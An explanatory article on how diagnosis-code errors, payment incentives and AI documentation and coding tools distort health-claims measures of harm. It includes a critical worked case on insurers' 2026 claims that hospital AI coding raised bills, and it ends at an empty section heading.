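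Researchers disagree about whether diagnosis codes for the severity of retinopathy are reliable. *Effect of ICD-9 to ICD-10 Transition on Accuracy of Codes* (Cai, Michalak and colleagues) concluded that database researchers can rely on them. *Diabetic Retinal Disease Characterization* (Dohm, Bahrainian and colleagues, 2025) found that the codes agreed with trained graders' scores of photographs only 39% of the time, while a manual review of the charts agreed with the graders 59% of the time. Both papers may be right if the codes match the charts but the charts are often wrong about severity. However, Dohm's sample had only 87 patients and was deliberately chosen to include similar numbers at each severity level, so agreement could differ among ordinary patients.

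An AI result can also become the recorded diagnosis. The trial protocol *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* matches each result from a screening program to a set of diagnosis codes, with a negative result corresponding to no complications or mild retinopathy. Staff in that trial check the diagnoses by hand. If a clinic codes directly from the program's report without checking, cases the program misses will be coded as healthy, so the codes will match the AI's results even when it is wrong.

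### How false cases hide a doubled risk

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the formula that connects the true risk *p* to the risk an analyst sees in the codes, where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity:

observed rate = *p* · Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

The first term covers true cases that get a code, and the second covers people without the condition who get one by mistake.

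Suppose an AI tool doubles the risk of a complication, from 0.5% of patients to 1.0%, and the billing codes for it have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5% in both groups. Of 100,000 users, 1,000 have the complication and 800 of them get the code. Another 495 people, 0.5% of the remaining 99,000, get the code in error, so the observed rate is 1.295%. Among 100,000 non-users, there are 400 true coded cases and about 498 false ones, for a rate of 0.898%. The observed risk ratio is therefore 1.44 instead of 2, and fewer than half of the coded cases among non-users are real.

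The ratio shrinks because both groups have almost the same number of false cases. Missed cases don't have this effect, since they reduce both counts by the same proportion:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate, users | Observed rate, non-users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.000% | 0.500% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.800% | 0.400% | 2.00 |
| 100% | 99.5% | 1.495% | 0.998% | 1.50 |
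| 80% | 99.5% | 1.295% | 0.898% | 1.44 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.599% | 0.350% | 1.71 |

A strict rule that misses half the cases can therefore give a better estimate of the ratio than a loose rule that misses a fifth. But missed cases still matter when the aim is to show that the rate of harm is below a stated limit.

The two measures affect the ratio only through the likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), or how many times more likely a true case is to get the code than a non-case. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* proposes the likelihood ratio as a planning tool. It is 160 in the example. Kline and colleagues measured a likelihood ratio of 111 for lung clots after a month. At that value, the same doubling would appear as 1.35.

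So equal error in both groups usually hides harm or benefit, much as hidden users do. The study in the example would need about 2.3 times as many patients to detect the difference as it would with perfect codes. Chance can still push a single study's result either way, and errors that differ between users and non-users can bias it in either direction. Goldstein and colleagues think analysts should assume by default that the errors differ.

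### Correcting the count and reporting a range

An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover the true risk:

*p* = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the users in the example, this is (0.01295 − 0.005) / 0.795, or 1.0%. The same calculation gives 0.5% for the non-users, so the ratio is 2 again.

The correction becomes unstable when false cases make up most of the observed rate, because the analyst is then subtracting one small number from another of nearly the same size. In the example, an assumed specificity of 99.7% would give a corrected ratio of 1.7. An assumed specificity of 99.2% would give 5.1, and 99.0% would give the non-users a negative risk, which is impossible. An error of half a percentage point is small. Even with more than 5,000 people in their first cohort, Columbo and colleagues had a 95% interval for specificity that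 was this wide, from 98.8% to 99.3%. Errors in the assumed sensitivity change both corrected risks but cancel out of the ratio.

If there is money for it, reading the chart of every coded case in both groups is a more reliable remedy, and it is one of the options in FDA's guidance. In the example, this leaves 800 true cases among users and 400 among non-users, and the ratio is 2 as long as the codes miss the same share of true cases in each group. Applying one average PPV to both groups doesn't work, because it shrinks both counts by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 1.44.

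When analysts have only estimates of the error, FDA recommends a quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how much the error could have changed the result. In the probabilistic version, the analyst gives sensitivity and specificity each a range of plausible values, usually from a validation study. A computer draws a value from each range, corrects the data, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention*, a study of people who inject drugs in Vancouver, did this 10,000 times to allow for errors in identifying who had received treatment. It reported the median and the interval containing 95% of the results.

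Such an analysis can change a conclusion. In *Studies based on health administrative data regarding rare outcomes*, Malham, Benchimol and colleagues (2026) applied one to studies of cancer risk in people with childhood bowel disease. They concluded that the studies had significantly underestimated the risk because the records listed people as having the disease when they did not.

Some draws give impossible results, such as a negative risk, and analysts often discard them. Goldstein and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because it treats the remaining draws as equally likely when some fit the data much better. A negative risk can also be a sign that the assumed specificity is too low. False cases can't outnumber coded cases, so an observed rate of 0.898% among non-users means that specificity in that group is at least about 99.1%. If a validation study from another hospital puts it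 at 98.8%, that figure doesn't fit these patients, and the analyst needs to review some charts from their own data.

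## How payment rules and AI tools change what gets coded

Coding errors often differ between AI users and everyone else, or change in rate over time, and either makes a count of harms harder to correct. Insurers pay hospitals according to what they code, so coding changes when prices change. It may also change when a hospital installs software that drafts its notes or suggests its codes.

### How one diagnosis can double a payment

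To assign a hospital stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), Medicare starts with the main reason for the stay, such as pneumonia. Most of these broad groups split into two or three severity levels based on the patient's secondary diagnoses. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) gives pneumonia as an example: Medicare pays $4,175 without complications, $5,691 with a minor complication, and $8,505 with a major one, such as acute respiratory failure. A hospital can list up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and the most serious one generally sets the level for the whole stay, so a single code can double the payment. Sepsis and respiratory failure both raise the payment, and a safety analyst might also count them as harm.

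Doctors also bill office visits at several levels, with higher levels paying more for more complex visits. A law-firm note on JD Supra reports that Cotiviti, which checks claims for insurers, found a significant rise in high-level visits and a corresponding fall in lower-level ones. Cotiviti considered overcoding a likely cause, but visit levels alone can't show whether the visits had become more complex.

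In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, Medicare pays insurers more for members whose diagnoses add up to a higher risk score. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. If an AI product is more common in private plans, its users will look sicker than equally healthy non-users in traditional Medicare.

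### How hospitals respond to prices

In 1988, Medicare changed some prices for reasons unrelated to how sick patients were. Many diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), the codes that set hospital payments, came in pairs, with a higher-paid code for patients who had complications or were at least 70. Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices, which raised the higher-paid codes by 11% on average and lowered the others by 6%. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011) summarises what the economist Leemore Dafny found in a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals moved patients into the higher-paid codes, especially where the price gap had widened most, and gained an estimated $330–425 million a year. Dafny found little change in the number of admissions or the intensity of care for the affected conditions. An analyst counting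 complication codes would have seen a rise that had little to do with how sick patients were.

In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, a working paper that led to their 2004 article, Silverman and Skinner (2001) studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Doctors often find these conditions hard to tell apart, but hospitals received about $2,000 more for the other infections than for pneumonia. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit. The share then dropped significantly after lawsuits and bad publicity. Differences in the patients that for-profit hospitals may attract would not easily explain the drop.

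More recent growth is harder to interpret. The inspector general compared Medicare stays in the 2014 and 2019 fiscal years:

| Severity level | Change in number of stays | Average stay, 2014 | Average stay, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +19% | 6.9 days | 6.4 days |
| Medium | −12% | 4.7 days | 4.3 days |
| Low | −22% | 3.3 days | 3.0 days |
| All stays, including those without a level | −5% | 5.1 days | 4.9 days |

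The HHS Office of Inspector General argued that sicker patients should stay longer, so the growth in high-severity stays probably came from billing. It also found that 54% of these stays reached the top severity level because of just one diagnosis. CMS declined to do the targeted reviews the inspector general recommended. The American Hospital Association objected that the analysis ignored the growing complexity of care, according to HFMA (2021), an association for hospital finance staff.

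The table also shows how recoding can make care look better. Patients near the top of the medium-severity group probably stay longer than most of that group but not as long as most high-severity patients, so moving them up a level shortens the average stay in both groups. An AI tool that prompted hospitals to do this would seem to shorten stays at each level even if no patient went home any earlier. Some of the shortening in the table may be real, since stays also became shorter in groups without severity levels.

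Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, tried to separate changes in coding from changes in how sick patients were, using 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. They modelled how hospitals coded patients of a given age, prior health and length of stay in 2011, then applied the model to later years, adjusting for the switch to ICD-10. Top-severity stays per capita rose by 41% by 2019, but the model predicted a rise of only 13%. The team calls the unexplained two-thirds of the growth an upper bound on the increase in upcoding, because patients may have become sicker in ways the data didn't capture. They also define "upcoding" more broadly than most writers, including accurate coding of severity that hospitals had previously left out.

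Some individual codes changed much faster. Hospitals coded acute respiratory failure with low oxygen in 9.0% of simple pneumonia stays in 2016 and 16.7% in 2019. Someone who evaluated a lung-scan AI over those years by counting this code could have blamed the AI for nearly doubling the rate of respiratory failure.

### When the safety measure affects payment

Since October 2008, Medicare has refused to pay extra for certain infections and injuries that patients acquire in hospital. Hospitals mark on the claim whether each condition was present on admission. They lose money if they report that a patient caught a targeted infection on the ward, but not if they mark the infection as present on admission or leave it out.

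Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of nonpayment for preventable infections in U.S. hospitals*, measured the policy's effect using infection-surveillance data from 398 hospitals or health systems instead of bills. After allowing for earlier trends, they found no significant change in bloodstream infections from central lines (1.00 times the rate expected without the policy) or urinary infections from catheters (1.03 times). Any sudden drop in billing codes for these infections after the policy began would therefore reflect changes in coding more than changes in infections. Infection Control Today's *CMS Policy to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Conditions Had Minimal Impact* (2018) reports that hospitals used the penalised codes far less often than national estimates of these conditions would suggest.

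Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, compared states to find infections that hospitals had wrongly marked as present on admission. Hospitals in states with strict rules for reporting infections gave better care on most measures, so they should cause fewer infections and spot more of those that patients bring with them. The claims contradicted this pattern, which suggests that hospitals in the other states were marking some infections that began in their care as present on admission, or not reporting them. The team estimated that 18.5% of the nearly 60,000 infections marked as present on admission each year, or more than 10,000, had begun in hospital. This estimate assumes that the team adequately adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

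Chart reviews have produced conflicting evidence about how common this is. One review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found many such errors, while the inspector general's review of a few hundred records nationwide found very little evidence of them. Bastani and colleagues point out that samples this small give unreliable estimates for rare infections. The errors could also result from poor communication between nurses and coders rather than deliberate miscoding.

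Bedsores are a less clear case. A severe bedsore raises the payment if the patient arrives with it, but can lead to a penalty if it develops in hospital. Averill, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation*, report that severe bedsores coded as present on admission rose from 139,991 in 2010 to 159,342 in 2014, while the number coded as hospital-acquired stayed at about 22,000. They doubt that hospitals miscoded many hospital-acquired bedsores as present on admission, because that would have made the hospital-acquired count fall. This is a reasonable argument that miscoding was not increasing, but the payment rule began before 2010, so some hospitals could have been miscoding at a steady rate throughout.

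Hospital-acquired bedsores coded as mild or without a stage, which didn't affect payment, rose from 83,545 to 132,062. Relabelled severe cases can't explain most of this increase, which was more than twice the total number of severe cases. A federal programme that reviewed patients' charts estimated that the total number of hospital-acquired bedsores fell by 23.5% over the same period. Averill and colleagues, three of whom worked for 3M's health information business, distrust that estimate, partly because the programme applied rates from Medicare patients to younger people.

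### How coded severity flattered readmission rates

Another Medicare programme penalises hospitals when more patients return within 30 days than their age, sex and recorded illnesses would predict. After Congress created it in 2010, adjusted readmission rates fell. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* describes a study that attributed 63% of the fall to how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the penalties and 20% at others.

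Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, attribute this to a change in Medicare's electronic claim form rather than to gaming. Around January 2011, the maximum number of diagnoses on the form rose from ten to 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 70% listed at least eleven. Patients suddenly looked sicker, so the model predicted more readmissions, and the same actual number looked like an improvement. When the team used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim across the whole period, the extra yearly decline in readmissions after the programme's creation shrank from 1.04 percentage points to 0.54.

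Many of the added codes were probably correct. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) found that, across 48 million hospital stays, the number of disease categories recorded per patient jumped by 18.4% when the form changed. The recorded diagnoses also became slightly better at predicting who would return to hospital. The fuller records described patients better, but they made it harder to compare rates from before and after the change.

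### Upcoding, fuller coding and earlier detection

If recorded respiratory failure rises after a hospital installs an AI tool, the claims alone can't show why. Oxygen measurements and treatment records can help:

| Explanation | Oxygen measurements | Treatment | Actual respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcoding | Don't support many of the new codes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correction of earlier undercoding | Support the new codes, and would have supported a code for many earlier patients who had none | Unchanged | Unchanged |
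| Earlier detection | Support the new codes, often at a milder stage | Starts sooner | Unchanged or lower |
| More harm | Show more patients with dangerously low oxygen than before | More patients need it | Higher |

A coding tool might both find true diagnoses that doctors forgot to list and suggest doubtful ones. Checking which codes increased helps tell these effects apart. A tool that makes records more complete should add diagnoses whether or not they raise the payment. If nearly all the new codes raise the payment, upcoding is more likely, though the hospital may have set the tool to look for accurate codes that do so.

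Earlier detection can also change how a case is recorded. A hospital can usually mark an infection as present on admission only if staff find it within about 48 hours of the patient's arrival. Suppose a patient arrives with an infection that staff would normally notice on the third day, and an AI warning system finds it on the first. The infection counts as present on admission, so the hospital's recorded infection rate falls even though the AI didn't prevent any infection. Earlier treatment may still have helped the patient, but the infection rate doesn't measure that.

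### How an AI tool changes the measurement

AI tools can now change both the notes and the codes. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an insurers' report, describes how AI scribes make notes longer and more specific, and how coding programs then search the notes and laboratory results for more diagnoses to bill. Researchers who use these records to judge such a tool are therefore relying on records the tool has altered.

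Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 patients have a complication, and coders normally capture 60% of these cases. After a hospital installs an AI tool, they capture 90%. For simplicity, assume there are no false codes:

| Situation | True cases | Share captured | Coded cases | Change in the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | |
| Tool has no effect on patients | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | +50% |
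| Tool prevents a third of cases | 667 | 90% | 600 | None |
| Tool prevents half of cases | 500 | 90% | 450 | −25% |
| Tool causes 20% more cases | 1,200 | 90% | 1,080 | +80% |

If an AI tool makes notes more complete, the share of complications recorded in claims might rise from 60% to 90%. A harmless tool would then appear to increase complications by 50%, and one that prevented a third of them would appear to have no effect. If a tool instead made notes less complete and the share fell from 90% to 60%, true complications could rise by half without any increase in the claims.

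Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, which means that recording error differs between the groups under comparison. Missed cases then no longer cancel out of the ratio between users and non-users. Without false codes, it becomes:

measured ratio = true ratio × (share captured with the tool / share captured without it)

Adding patients narrows the interval around the wrong ratio but doesn't remove this error. With 100,000 patients in each group, 600 and 900 coded cases give a ratio of 1.5 with a 95% interval of about 1.35 to 1.66, although the true ratio is 1. Comparing hospitals with and without the tool has the same problem, because the tool changes coding only at the hospitals that have it.

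False codes can add to the distortion. If the tool also raised the rate of false codes among patients without the complication from 0.1% to 0.5%, the measured ratio in this example would be about 2.0.

The same tool can make a hospital's results look better by recording more of the illnesses patients already had. Suppose 50 of 1,000 surgical patients die, both before and after the hospital installs it. A risk model built on older records predicts death for 9% of patients with a kidney disease code and 4% of the others. If 200 patients have the code, the model predicts 18 + 32 = 50 deaths. If the tool helps coders find kidney disease in another 100 patients, the model predicts 27 + 28 = 55. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths falls from 1.00 to 0.91, and the hospital seems to have prevented one in eleven of the predicted deaths.

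Both errors can affect the same study. If coded complications rise by 50% because of better capture, and predicted complications rise by 10% because patients look sicker, the adjusted ratio is 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. This is closer to the truth than 1.5 only because the two errors happen to partly offset each other.

An analyst can reduce the second error by measuring patients' earlier illnesses from records that predate the tool, or by limiting how many codes count, as Ody and colleagues did. The limit worked for the new claim form because hospitals already listed the most important diagnoses first. It may not work for an AI tool that reorders codes or replaces vague ones with more severe ones.

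To correct the first error, the analyst needs to estimate capture separately with and without the tool, by reviewing charts from both groups, including those of patients without the code. A single sensitivity figure from before the tool was in use would leave the false 50% increase in place. If an AI scribe wrote the notes for one group and doctors wrote them for the other, the reviewers also need laboratory results, scans and other measurements that hospitals collected the same way for both.

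## Worked case: AI documentation tools and hospital bills

In 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a national federation of American insurers, and its data company, Blue Health Intelligence, used insurance claims data to argue that AI was already doing harm. They said hospitals that installed it were charging more for the same care. The harm is mainly to whoever pays the bill, although a wrong diagnosis can also stay in a patient's record. The insurers have a lot of data and a plausible explanation, but they haven't shown that AI caused the increase, or how much of it was improper.

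### What the insurers counted

The March 2026 report by Wennberg and colleagues covers hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for plans with about 62 million members. The team kept only payment groups with more than one severity level, and called a stay complex if its secondary diagnoses put it in a higher-paid level. In the tenth of hospitals where the complex share grew fastest, it rose by 13.1 percentage points, to 59.8% of stays, compared with a rise of 4.2 points, to 55.4%, in the other hospitals.

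To estimate the cost, the team calculated what the stays of 2024–2025 would have cost if the mix of complex and simple stays had stayed the same as in 2022–2023. They attribute about 20% of the growth in inpatient spending per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. That spending grew by about 9%, so coding would have added about 1.8%.

More severe codes could mean that patients were sicker, so the team looked for a diagnosis whose treatment also appears on the bill. They chose anaemia after heavy bleeding (code D62) in women who had just given birth, because severe cases often need a blood transfusion and transfusions have their own codes. For this comparison, they regrouped the hospitals by whether the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had grown by at least 30%. The last column below is the anaemia share divided by the transfusion share, calculated from their figures.

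| Hospitals | Period | Stays with anaemia code | Stays with transfusion | Anaemia codes per transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | Spring 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5.0 |
| High growth | Early 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10.3 |
| Low growth | Spring 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 7.2 |
| Low growth | Early 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 7.5 |

One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The system had put the anaemia code on 2.9% of its maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

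### Nobody recorded which hospitals used AI

The study does not measure hospitals' exposure to AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 federal survey in which nearly 33% of hospitals reported using generative AI, and a smaller survey of 43 non-profit respondents in which 60% were testing or had deployed AI scribes. They also list vendor press releases. None of this evidence shows whether the hospitals in the fastest-growing tenth used AI more than the others did.

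A companion web page, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, adds a comparison tied to a date. The association looked at hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had publicly announced the use of AI. At one of them, a measure of complexity rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. However, the comparison covers a single facility, and nothing suggests that the association chose it at random. An announcement can also come months before or after staff start using the software.

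The association then looked at all facilities nationwide and found that some "followed the same patterns we see in known AI adopters". Using this finding as evidence about AI would be circular, because a hospital whose coding rose for some other reason, such as a new billing consultant, would also match the pattern and seem to confirm that AI raises coding.

Missing data on which hospitals used the tools could also hide a real effect. If most hospitals were trying these tools by late 2024, the slower-growing group contained many AI users, and the gap between the groups would understate the tools' effect.

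The study's main argument that AI drove the increase rests on timing, but its own figures weaken that argument. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline period before significant AI adoption and 2024–2025 as the period when early adopters deployed it more widely. In the fastest-growing tenth, the complex share had already climbed from 46.8% to 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, which is more than half of the whole increase. It rose by about 1.2 points a quarter during that period and about 1.1 points a quarter over the next five quarters. If generative AI drove the increase, the share should have risen faster as more hospitals adopted it. Some hospitals may have used older coding software from the start, but in that case the baseline wasn't free of AI.

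The best evidence that these tools raise coded severity comes from the companies selling them. The study's appendix lists a vendor announcement of a 4% increase in coding complexity at one California health system, and case studies that credit software with $5.3 million and $11.3 million a year in new revenue at two others. *Policy brief*, a paper on what it calls the coding arms race, observes that vendors first sold AI scribes as a way to reduce burnout and increasingly sell them on revenue. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate these gains and to publicise only their best customers, but probably not all of their claims are false. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports the vendors' defence that the tools correct years of under-documentation. Insurers and vendors therefore largely agree that AI leads hospitals to code more,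 but disagree about whether the added codes are right.

### Sorting hospitals by the result

Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by the growth they wanted to explain. Any such ranking produces a top tenth with fast growth, whatever the cause, so the gap between 13.1 and 4.2 points isn't by itself a sign that something unusual happened at those hospitals.

Chance adds to the gap. A hospital needed only 500 admissions over three years to enter the study, or about 42 a quarter. If half of a hospital's stays are complex, at that size the difference between two quarters has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 42), or about 11 percentage points, by chance alone. Small hospitals that happened to have few complex stays in the first quarter and many in the last would tend to end up in the top tenth. But chance can't be the main explanation, because the group's complex share rose in ten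 of the eleven quarters after the first. If chance in the first and last quarters had caused the increase, the share would have stayed roughly flat in between.

The fastest-growing tenth of hospitals began at 46.8%, compared with 51.2% for the others, and the hospitals with high growth in anaemia codes began at about half the others' rate. Both groups may have been undercoding in 2022. A coding tool would produce more growth at a hospital that had been forgetting to list anaemia than at one that already listed it.

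The study's conclusion that the top tenth of hospitals drove much of the rise also looks doubtful. If all hospitals were the same size, the top tenth would have contributed 0.1 × 13.1 = 1.3 points to the overall increase and the rest 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.8 points, or about three-quarters of the rise. To account for half, the top tenth would need about 24% of all stays.

The cost estimate has a related weakness. Comparing the actual mix of stays with an earlier mix removes the effect of price changes, but it attributes every shift towards complex stays to coding, including any caused by sicker patients. Crespin and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and still called their unexplained remainder an upper bound, so the Blue Cross figure should be called one too.

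### What transfusions can and can't show

Checking a diagnosis against its treatment is a good idea, because it is harder for a hospital to bill for a transfusion that never happened than to add a diagnosis. But the check only works if patients who truly have the condition usually get the treatment.

Most women with this anaemia code don't receive a transfusion, because doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe cases and give iron for milder ones. Even at the low-growth hospitals, where nobody suspects a sudden change, there were seven or more anaemia codes for every transfusion. If the code were valid only with a transfusion, at least 85% of those hospitals' codes would be wrong too.

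Coding rules don't require a transfusion either. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, Cheryl Ericson, a coding specialist at a consultancy, notes that hospitals may report a secondary diagnosis if it led to evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra nursing. She adds that doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract. She also suggests that safety campaigns about maternal bleeding have made staff quicker to recognise it. They may have, but the campaigns should have affected the low-growth hospitals too. Ericson concedes that some hospitals over-report this anaemia and that some consulting companies have pushed the limits. She would not prompt a doctor to add the diagnosis when the only evidence is a routine daily blood count.

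The change in the ratio of anaemia codes to transfusions is more informative than its level. Transfusions at the high-growth hospitals rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2% of stays, although the study calls them flat. Anaemia codes tripled, so the number of codes per transfusion doubled. Hospitals were giving the code to women who were, on average, less ill than those who received it in 2022.

The low-growth hospitals provide a rough estimate of how much of the 8.3-point rise was catching up. In early 2025, they had 7.5 anaemia codes per transfusion. At that ratio, a hospital that transfused 1.2% of its maternity patients would code anaemia in about 9% of them. By this estimate, about 5 points of the rise brought the high-growth hospitals up to the low-growth hospitals' ratio, and the remaining 3.3 points took them above it. Because the published transfusion rates are rounded, the 9% could be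 anywhere from about 8% to 10%. The calculation also assumes the low-growth hospitals coded correctly, which nobody has checked.

The audit is much stronger evidence that some of the codes were wrong, because someone checked them against patients' charts. If the audited cases are representative of that hospital system's coded cases, fewer than 4.7% of its maternity patients had both the code and the condition in 2024 (20% of 23.5%), and more than 18.8% had the code without meeting the criteria. However, that upper limit of 4.7% is higher than the 2.9% who had any anaemia code in 2022, so the hospital system could have found some real cases that it used to miss while adding a far larger number of false ones.

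But the insurer chose this system because it was extreme, and its own clinicians judged the charts. The study doesn't give the number of charts or the criteria, and it reports no audit of the same hospitals in 2022 or of ordinary hospitals in 2024. Without those, it is unclear whether the share of valid codes fell when coding rose. The share may have been low everywhere all along, particularly if the insurer's criteria were stricter than those doctors use. The study also doesn't specify whether this system used AI.

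Whether the extra codes were improper hardly matters to an analyst counting complications. Coded anaemia tripled at the high-growth hospitals. If transfusions are a fair guide to severe bleeding, the true increase was about 1.5-fold, and the rest came from coding milder cases. Transfusions would be a better outcome measure for a safety study because, although they miss milder harm, a documentation tool is less likely to change how often they appear on a bill.

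### The estimate of $942 million

The anaemia code accounts for only a small part of the spending. Wennberg and colleagues put its cost at $22 million, while the companion page says that about $663 million in inpatient spending "may be tied" to AI coding tools, and that more aggressive coding may also explain $1.67 billion or more of spending on outpatients. The check against treatment therefore covers about 3% of the inpatient figure. The page also says the $22 million arose in a single year, whereas the study spreads it over the whole period. HFMA (2026) dropped the "may be" when it reported the results to hospital finance staff, writing that AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending.

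In September the association published a new inpatient estimate of $942 million. The Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) describes this as the added cost of more intense care in 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, and attributes $653 million of it to secondary diagnoses. The association's members cover more than 100 million people, so if the estimate applies to all of them, it comes to less than $5 per person per year.

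The new analysis adds a second example, major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% among patients who had this surgery, and recorded excess acid in the body by 33%. Recorded anaemia also increased, but transfusions again did not. This shows that the pattern isn't confined to childbirth, but the percentages are hard to judge without knowing how common the diagnoses were at the start. A 55% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3.1% of patients, or from 20% to 31%.

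Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's explanation that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to find. I think this is the most convincing part of the insurers' case, and it shows why "true or false" is too simple a test.

An abnormal blood test can make a diagnosis technically correct without changing what the doctors do. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, said many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but some "just don't really matter" to the patient's care, even though they raise the payment.

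The insurers' own staff are more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, told CNBC that several factors affect coding and that AI tools are "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought AI-enabled upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

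### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, calls such claims unsubstantiated. It argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It also points to changes in coding guidelines.

These explanations are reasonable for hospitals as a whole but fit the anaemia figures poorly. Births have not moved to outpatient clinics in large numbers. Coded anaemia also tripled at some maternity wards and barely changed at others. An ageing population doesn't explain that difference, and neither do new guidelines, which apply to every hospital at once.

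The association's main figure is a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. A hospital's case-mix index is the average payment weight of its stays, and those weights depend on the diagnoses the hospital codes. Upcoding would raise the index just as sicker patients would, so the rise can't be used to tell which of the two happened.

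Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake. Insurers pay less if they can persuade regulators and hospitals that severe codes are suspect, and the American Hospital Association complains that some insurers already cut payments automatically without reading the patient's record. It also notes that insurers gain from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, and cites a MedPAC estimate of $40 billion in overpayments linked to upcoding. The point about motives is fair, but it doesn't make the hospitals' codes more accurate.

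### A study that knew who used the software

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), led by A Jay Holmgren, had data that the insurers lacked on which physicians used AI scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* covers 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians in one health system, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. The team compared changes in billing between adopters and non-adopters. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it less likely that adopters' billing was already rising faster.

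Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than they otherwise would have (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75). Medicare uses these units to measure the work and cost of a service and to set its payment. UCSF puts the increase at 5.8%, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates, whereas one scribe vendor quoted in the insurers' study advertises $13,000.

Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week, or 2.8%, which accounts for roughly half of the extra units. Changes in coding can't explain those visits. The other half came from billing more per visit, and it isn't possible to tell from the study whether clinicians provided more care or coded more of the care they provided. The split is uncertain because the interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

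Two of the study's adjustments make the second half harder to interpret. The team adjusted for visit length, so longer visits are not an obvious explanation for the higher billing. It also adjusted for a score of patients' other illnesses, which analysts usually build from diagnosis codes. If the scribe led doctors to record more illnesses, this adjustment could have removed part of the coding effect the team was looking for.

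Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, which is probably right. But a fuller note makes a higher billing code easier to defend whether or not the visit was more complex. Insurers may also not count a claim as denied if they pay it at a lower level.

Physicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who did may have been planning to take on more patients anyway. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes an earlier matched comparison across 12 specialties that instead found no significant change in billing units with one AI scribe. Neither study tests the insurers' main claim, which concerns hospital stays and software that searches records for extra diagnoses.

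### Records that would settle the dispute

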